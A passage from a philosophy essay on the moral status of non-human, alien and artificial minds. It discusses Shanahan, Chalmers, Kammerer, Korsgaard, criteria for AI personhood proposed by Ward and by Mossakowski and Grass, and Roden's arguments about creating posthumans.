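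Shanahan thinks people would settle how to talk about such a being by spending time with it, studying how it works and arguing about it. They might never agree, but he denies, as he does with chatbots, that there would be any hidden fact for them to discover. If its behaviour remained unintelligible whatever they did, he thinks our words for consciousness would not apply to it, so it would be a mistake to say that it could still have experiences they would never know about. In a 2025 essay, he imagines a diagram of possible minds and says that this being, if it belongs there at all, belongs next to a brick, even if its behaviour is as complex as that of a whole human society.

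The argument doesn't fully support the comparison with the brick. We understand bricks well enough to say that they aren't conscious. If our words for consciousness don't apply to the unintelligible being, we shouldn't say either that it is conscious or that it isn't. Shanahan says that it would be next to the brick for a different reason. Even so, the diagram shows both as having no capacity for consciousness, which looks like an answer to a question that he thinks we cannot ask.

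Shanahan's argument also depends on how far we may intervene to make an encounter possible. He counts a paralysed patient as someone we could meet, because doctors might cure the paralysis. Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, who feel and think but aren't disposed to act, are a harder case. Engineers might connect their brains to artificial bodies, but Strawson would object that this turns them into agents and doesn't show that they had purposes before. If connecting them counts as meeting them, very few minds are hidden in principle. If it doesn't, Shanahan has to say that talk of their experiences makes no sense, but most people who hear Strawson's story seem to understand it.

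A hyperplastic agent would probably be easier to meet than the Weather Watchers. It would use energy and protect itself, so we could discover some of its purposes by interfering with its supplies or offering it materials, though its beliefs might remain a mystery. If it worked on a very different timescale, we might also need instruments to see its purposes. A climbing bean plant seems to do nothing at a glance, but a speeded-up film shows its tip circling until it touches a pole. Shanahan mentions that differences of timescale would make encounters with aliens harder, as they would with plants, but these differences need not make encounters impossible.

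Suppose, though, that the white cube lands in the world of Nagel's nine-year-olds, who could never learn enough to decode the computation and meet its inhabitant. By Shanahan's standard, they should conclude that words like "purpose" and "experience" don't apply to anything in the cube. Then adults arrive from another planet, decode the computation, and meet an agent that has been building shelters in its simulated world for a thousand years. It would be very odd to say that the agent came into existence when the adults arrived, or when someone first became clever enough to find it.

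Shanahan could say that the inhabitant was never hidden in principle, since it was possible for *someone* to meet it. But then an agent could be hidden from every human, as long as some cleverer creature could find it. Davidson could likewise claim only that every thinker is intelligible to some possible interpreter. Neither claim would help us work out what all agents are like, because we don't know what every possible interpreter could understand.

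## What follows for how non-human minds should be treated?

If an agent can live inside a cube that seems to do nothing but give off heat, people could kill it without knowing they had killed anything. Whether they would wrong it depends on whether it has *moral status*, meaning that it matters for its own sake when people decide what to do. On most views, a dog has moral status and a cup does not, though breaking the cup may wrong its owner.

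Philosophers have proposed rational agency, selfhood and experience as conditions for moral status. If moral status requires a self, we owe nothing to a mind without one. This requirement excludes no minds if every possible mind has a self. But a philosopher who thinks selfhood is peculiar to human minds may recognise alien minds and still exclude them from moral concern. She can avoid this by denying that moral status requires a self, but then she has to say what it does require.

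Kant thought we owe nothing to animals themselves, because moral duties come from laws that rational beings make together. Critics often object that babies clearly matter, though they are not rational either. Korsgaard (2022), in *Précis of fellow creatures*, disagrees with Kant about animals but rejects this objection. She argues that a baby is a human being at an early stage of life, not a different kind of being. This reply does not extend to the ice creature, which never examines its reasons at any stage of its life.

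### An agent that feels nothing

Suppose that the ice creature wants warmth, plans its channels with a model of the ice, and feels nothing, though no known test could establish that last point. A mining company wants to draw off the heat from the vents, which would defeat everything the creature is trying to do. Would the company wrong the creature by taking the heat?

Someone who bases moral status on experience alone will deny it to a mind that feels nothing. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, leans towards this view. He imagines a runaway trolley that will kill either one conscious human or five zombies, which feel nothing, and he thinks we should save the human. He is much less sure about choosing between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies, but in practice he would save the planet, partly because he might be wrong about zombies. If there is a one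 in a thousand chance that a zombie matters as much as a chicken, then saving a thousand zombies is worth as much, on average, as saving one chicken. The same argument gives the mining company some reason to spare the ice creature, even if it probably has no moral status.

Chalmers argues that a conscious being can matter morally even if it never feels pleasure or pain, the experiences on which many philosophers base moral status. He imagines "philosophical Vulcans", who consciously perceive, think and act but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. They may still devote their lives to science because they judge it important. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive. He adds that a person whose joys and sorrows were extremely faint would matter as much as anyone else, and it is hard to see how the small step from faint feelings to none could make such a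 large moral difference.

The Vulcans make it harder to deny that the ice creature matters morally. Their goals seem to be a large part of why killing them is wrong, and the ice creature has goals too. The philosopher Declan Smithies describes a blob on the ocean floor that occasionally experiences brightness and nothing else. Chalmers is unsure whether it has any moral status. If flashes of brightness count for little, and so do goals without experience, it would be strange for adding the flashes to make the ice creature as wrong to kill as a human being. Chalmers can answer that a Vulcan's experience is tied to its goals, because the Vulcan consciously thinks about what it is trying to do. He suggests that things can be meaningful only to a conscious being, though he calls this explanation speculative. Someone who thinks the vent already matters to the ice creature, which keeps digging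 until it gets there, has little reason to accept that explanation.

### Ethics without sentience

In *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious*, Levy (2020) denies that moral standing requires experience and suggests that mental states that may have no felt quality can do much to support that standing. In *Ethics without sentience*, Kammerer goes further, arguing that experience probably has no special moral importance even in humans.

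Kammerer assumes that the mind is entirely physical. He thinks this leaves two possibilities. Phenomenal consciousness may not exist, as he believes, and then it cannot be what gives anyone moral status. Or it may exist but be a physical process very different from what introspection suggests. The second possibility creates two problems.

Borderline cases pose one problem. Suppose scientists discover that human experience consists in a certain way of broadcasting information around the brain, and that an octopus's brain does something similar but not quite the same. We picked out experience by looking inward at our own, which does not tell us how similar a process in another animal has to be to count as experience. We might know every fact about the octopus's brain and still have to *decide* whether to call the process "consciousness". It would be arbitrary to let a decision about a word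 settle how we may treat the octopus.

The other problem concerns our reasons for thinking that pain is bad. We seem to know this just by attending to a pain. But if introspection is wrong about what pain is, we should be less confident in our introspective judgments about its value. Kammerer compares this to the case of someone who thinks that we must obey God, and then learns that "God" refers to aliens who are running our world as a simulation. The aliens exist, but the believer's reasons for obeying God did not apply to them.

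Kammerer suggests basing ethics on something like desire instead. An animal's pain is bad, on this view, because the animal wants it to stop. We can define desires by what they do, so we don't need introspection to say what they are. The ice creature has desires, and the mining company would frustrate them, so the company has a moral reason to leave the vents alone. Kammerer imagines a scale rather than a neat division between beings that matter and beings that don't. It runs from the crude preferences that some biologists attribute to bacteria up to a person who cares about something and wants to go on caring about it.

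Kammerer's argument about introspection is weaker than it looks, because a woman might wrongly believe that her pain is not physical and still be right that it is bad. He allows that introspection might keep some authority, but thinks we should then trust it no more than our other moral impressions, many of which have turned out to be mistaken. Leonard Dung, who proposed the profile of agency with several dimensions, has defended the moral importance of sentience against Kammerer, who replied in *Sentientism still under threat* (2024).

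Desire also faces versions of the same two problems. First, it is unclear whether the ice creature wants warmth or merely has a drive towards it, and the facts may not settle where drives end and desires begin. Second, we may think frustrated desires matter largely because frustration feels bad. Dennett's test allows us to say that a chess program wants to win, but few people will feel sorry for it when it loses. Kammerer says that we should remove all traces of feeling from the concept of desire before using it in ethics, but then it is less obvious why satisfying desires is important.

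A desire-based view could also overlook suffering. Imagine a creature in agony that is too simple to want anything, even for the agony to stop. If only desires count, its agony doesn't matter. Galen Strawson would say this description makes no sense, because he counts displeasure as part of wanting. Anyone who thinks it does make sense has a reason to give experience some moral weight apart from desire.

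### Things that are good for an animal

Korsgaard's book *Fellow Creatures* (2018) bases moral status on the fact that things can be good or bad *for* an animal. A related paper, *Animal Selves and the Good*, starts with things that have no point of view. A whetstone is good for a knife because it helps the knife to cut, and rain is good for a plant because it helps the plant to stay alive. But an animal finds what it needs by perceiving the world, which works only if some things strike it as attractive and others as unpleasant. The animal then pursues what is good for it as an end. Korsgaard calls such ends "final goods" and thinks that they came into the world with animals.

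Korsgaard's moral argument begins with human choice. When we choose rationally, she says, we treat ourselves as "ends in ourselves", in both an active and a passive sense. In the active sense, we make laws for ourselves and others through our choices. In the passive sense, we take our own good to be worth pursuing simply because we are creatures for whom things can go well or badly. A dog cannot make moral laws, and Korsgaard thinks moral standards don't apply to what it does. But things can go well or badly for the dog too, so we must also treat its good as valuable. Laws can protect those who had no part in making them, as when parliaments of adults pass laws to protect children.

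Korsgaard earlier argued that we must value every rational being, and here she extends that argument to every sentient being, as Sebo (2019) explains in a review of the book. Both versions have the same weakness, which is that a selfish person might value his own good only because it is his. But the extended argument is convincing for anyone who already cares about strangers. If a stranger's toothache matters because it is bad for the stranger, it is hard to see why a dog's should not matter too.

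Korsgaard's theory gives the ice creature no moral status. The creature represents its surroundings and acts to maintain itself, as animals do in her account, but it finds nothing pleasant or painful. The vents are good for it only in the way that rain is good for a plant. Someone who bases moral status on experience alone would agree, but might disagree with her about Strawson's Weather Watchers. They would be disappointed if the company blotted out their sun, but Korsgaard explains final goods as the ends of action, and the Weather Watchers never act. It would be odd if nothing could be bad for them just because they can't defend themselves, so her theory probably needs to allow for goods that a creature can enjoy but not pursue.

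### Harm without a self

Each kind of eliminativism, including the denial that selves exist, leaves something that could explain what is wrong with hurting people. Metzinger denies that there are selves but not that there are organisms in pain. Churchland expects science to eliminate desires, so he can't say that harm consists in frustrating them, but he can still object to pain. Kammerer denies that pain has a felt quality but can say that the person in pain wants it to stop.

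An eliminativist who rejected both feelings and desires would have to rely on something like damage to explain how a mind can be wronged. Roden observes that people experience a severe loss of functional autonomy as harm. But boiling a pan of water destroys the functional autonomy of the bacteria in it, and hardly anyone thinks this wrongs them. Damage seems to matter morally when it is bad from some point of view, and this eliminativist has rejected the usual accounts of what a point of view is.

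Some philosophers think that suffering matters even if it belongs to nobody. Śāntideva, an eighth-century Indian Buddhist, argued that since no suffering has an owner, we should prevent all of it simply because it is suffering. On this view, I have no more reason to prevent my own pain tomorrow than yours. Parfit's reductionism about persons lends some support to a similar view.

Korsgaard's view implies the opposite. She says that value is "tethered", meaning that nothing can be good or bad without being good or bad for someone. An example shows why this might matter. A dentist who hurts a patient now to spare him worse pain next month leaves him better off. If the dentist hurt him to spare a stranger worse pain, the total amount of pain would fall just as much, but the patient would have a complaint. His complaint is hard to explain without saying that the two pains belong to different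 people. A Buddhist reductionist could reply that treating persons as real is useful in such cases, but then the patient's complaint depends on a convention.

Tethered value also has a drawback. Korsgaard accepts that we can't add what is good for one creature to what is good for another, because the total may not be good for anyone. So she can't say that five dogs suffering is worse than one dog suffering just because there is more suffering.

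The two sides may disagree less than they seem to about whether pain needs an owner. Śāntideva denies that experiences belong to a lasting self. Korsgaard does not need such a self, since by "self" she means a conscious subject whose unity over time comes in degrees. She thinks some things may be better or worse for animals with more of this unity. A mouse's toothache can be bad for the mouse even if the mouse has no plans for it to disrupt. The dentist's patient needs more unity than that, because the later relief makes up for the drilling only if the same subject has both.

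Some future beings might have very little unity of this kind. *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden 2013) takes up a suggestion by the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge that minds with very rich connections between them might have no lasting self. Such a being might be unable to experience itself as having a life that could go better or worse. Ethical theories based on respect for people's plans for their own lives would then offer little guidance on how to treat it. But it might still feel pain, and either Śāntideva's view or a modest version of Korsgaard's could explain why its pain would matter.

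### Conditions for artificial persons

Recent work on AI has had to choose criteria for systems that people are building. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, proposes three necessary conditions for being a person, which are the first three rows of the table. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, adopt all three and add three more for being a "subject", by which they mean a being with full moral status.

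| Condition | What it requires | Argued for, or carried over from humans? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Adapting to many situations in pursuit of coherent goals | Carried over from accounts of human persons, with an argument for how to test it |
| Theory of mind and language | Having beliefs about others' beliefs, and communicating with them | Argued for, but from a premise about human social life |
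| Self-awareness | Knowing about oneself, introspecting, and reflecting on one's goals | Mostly carried over from Locke and Frankfurt |
| Independent thought and norms | Thinking for oneself and developing norms of one's own | Briefly argued for: acting on principle brings some freedom of choice |
| Identity | Inner continuity over time | Carried over |
| First-person authority | Describing one's own mental states accurately without needing evidence | Carried over from Kant, Davidson and Elizabeth Anscombe |

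Ward argues that a system which adapts well to many situations has probably learned how the world works, which makes it more plausible that it has beliefs and goals. He also says that a system has agency to the extent that it is *useful* to describe it as having them. That may be a sensible rule for engineers, but it would be strange if being a person depended on whether other people found a description useful.

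The argument for requiring theory of mind is that persons must treat one another as persons, which they can't do without understanding that others have minds. This is a plausible account of life in a community, but it does not show that a being that had never met anyone else would fail to be a person. The ice creature fails this condition, but so would a human who had grown up completely alone and never learned to speak.

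One of the several parts of self-awareness, the ability to connect facts with oneself, seems useful to almost any agent. Ward borrows an example from the philosopher John Perry, who noticed that someone in a shop was leaving a trail of sugar. Perry had no reason to check his own bag until he realised that he was that person. An agent that could never make this connection would often fail to act on what it knew. But Ward also requires the ability to evaluate and change one's own goals. For this he relies on Frankfurt, who was explaining what distinguishes persons from animals and small children.

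Ward discusses identity but does not make it a condition for personhood. He finds it unclear which entity would be the person if a language model qualified. This is much like the puzzle about what the model's "I" refers to. Mossakowski and Grass require inner continuity but do not answer this question. They admit that nobody can check first-person authority from outside. Humans probably also have less of this authority than the condition suggests, since people are often wrong about how much pain they felt or why they made a choice.

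Mossakowski and Grass criticise current AI safety research as too centred on humans, but most of their own conditions come from theories of humans. They propose that people should protect a developing AI more as its personality becomes easier to recognise, and gradually reduce their control over it, as parents do with a child. A system that had learned to talk like a person might then get more protection than a less human-like system that mattered just as much morally.

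An AI system could also matter morally without being a person or a subject. Ward notes that the law protects animals from suffering without treating them as persons. Chalmers thinks engineers may build systems that consciously perceive and think before they build any that feel pleasure or pain. People could use such systems as tools if moral status requires pleasure or pain, but doing so could be a moral catastrophe if conscious thought is enough.

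### Can we judge posthuman lives in advance?

Technology might eventually produce beings to which none of these criteria clearly apply. Roden thinks we ought to consider whether creating such posthumans would be good or bad, since our own actions may bring them into existence. But he also thinks their lives might be so different from ours that we can't yet judge them.

Roden's reason is that posthumans would result from a long process whose outcome nobody could predict at the start. In the nineteenth century, George Boole and Gottlob Frege developed formal systems of logic that later contributed to programming languages, but nobody at the time could have predicted the effects of computers. Once some posthumans existed, he thinks we could study and judge them, perhaps with the help of beings who could communicate with both them and us. He concludes that since we have an interest in evaluating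 posthuman lives, we have an interest in making posthumans or becoming posthuman.

An obvious objection is that we should not create something potentially disastrous to find out whether it is. Roden himself mentions a novel by Charles Stross in which automated trading systems replace conscious beings and grind up inhabited planets for materials. According to the precautionary principle, anyone who wants to do something that might cause great harm must first show that it is safe enough. If Roden is right, nobody could show this about posthumans in advance.

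Roden replies that a very strict version of the principle would forbid almost everything, including giving up technology, since that might be disastrous too. A reasonable version would require some evidence of danger before we act. But he thinks this evidence won't be available until a technology is almost ready to produce posthumans, so even a cautious person has to let research get that far. Roden went further in an earlier abstract, *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis* (2011), where he claimed that precaution makes sense only if we know the worst case, and that his view rules out such knowledge.

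The earlier claim is implausible. Someone who finds an unlabelled bottle in a laboratory doesn't need to know the worst thing it could contain before deciding not to drink from it. Roden's later position is more reasonable, but it leaves very little time for caution if the evidence of danger arrives only when posthumans are about to appear. And an interest in understanding posthuman lives is only one among many, and it would have to be extremely strong to outweigh a serious risk to everyone alive.

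We can also know some of what would be bad for us without evaluating posthuman lives. If posthumans took all the land that grows our food, we would starve, whatever their own lives were like. People can therefore take precautions, such as testing a technology on a small scale and keeping the ability to stop. Roden accepts that posthumans might separate from human society gradually, which would give such precautions a better chance of working.

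Our ignorance is also a reason to be careful for the posthumans' own sake. If we can't tell whether a new kind of being would spend its life in agony, creating one exposes it to a risk it cannot consent to. We can usually still create it later if we wait, but once we have created it, we may not know how to help it if its life is unbearable.
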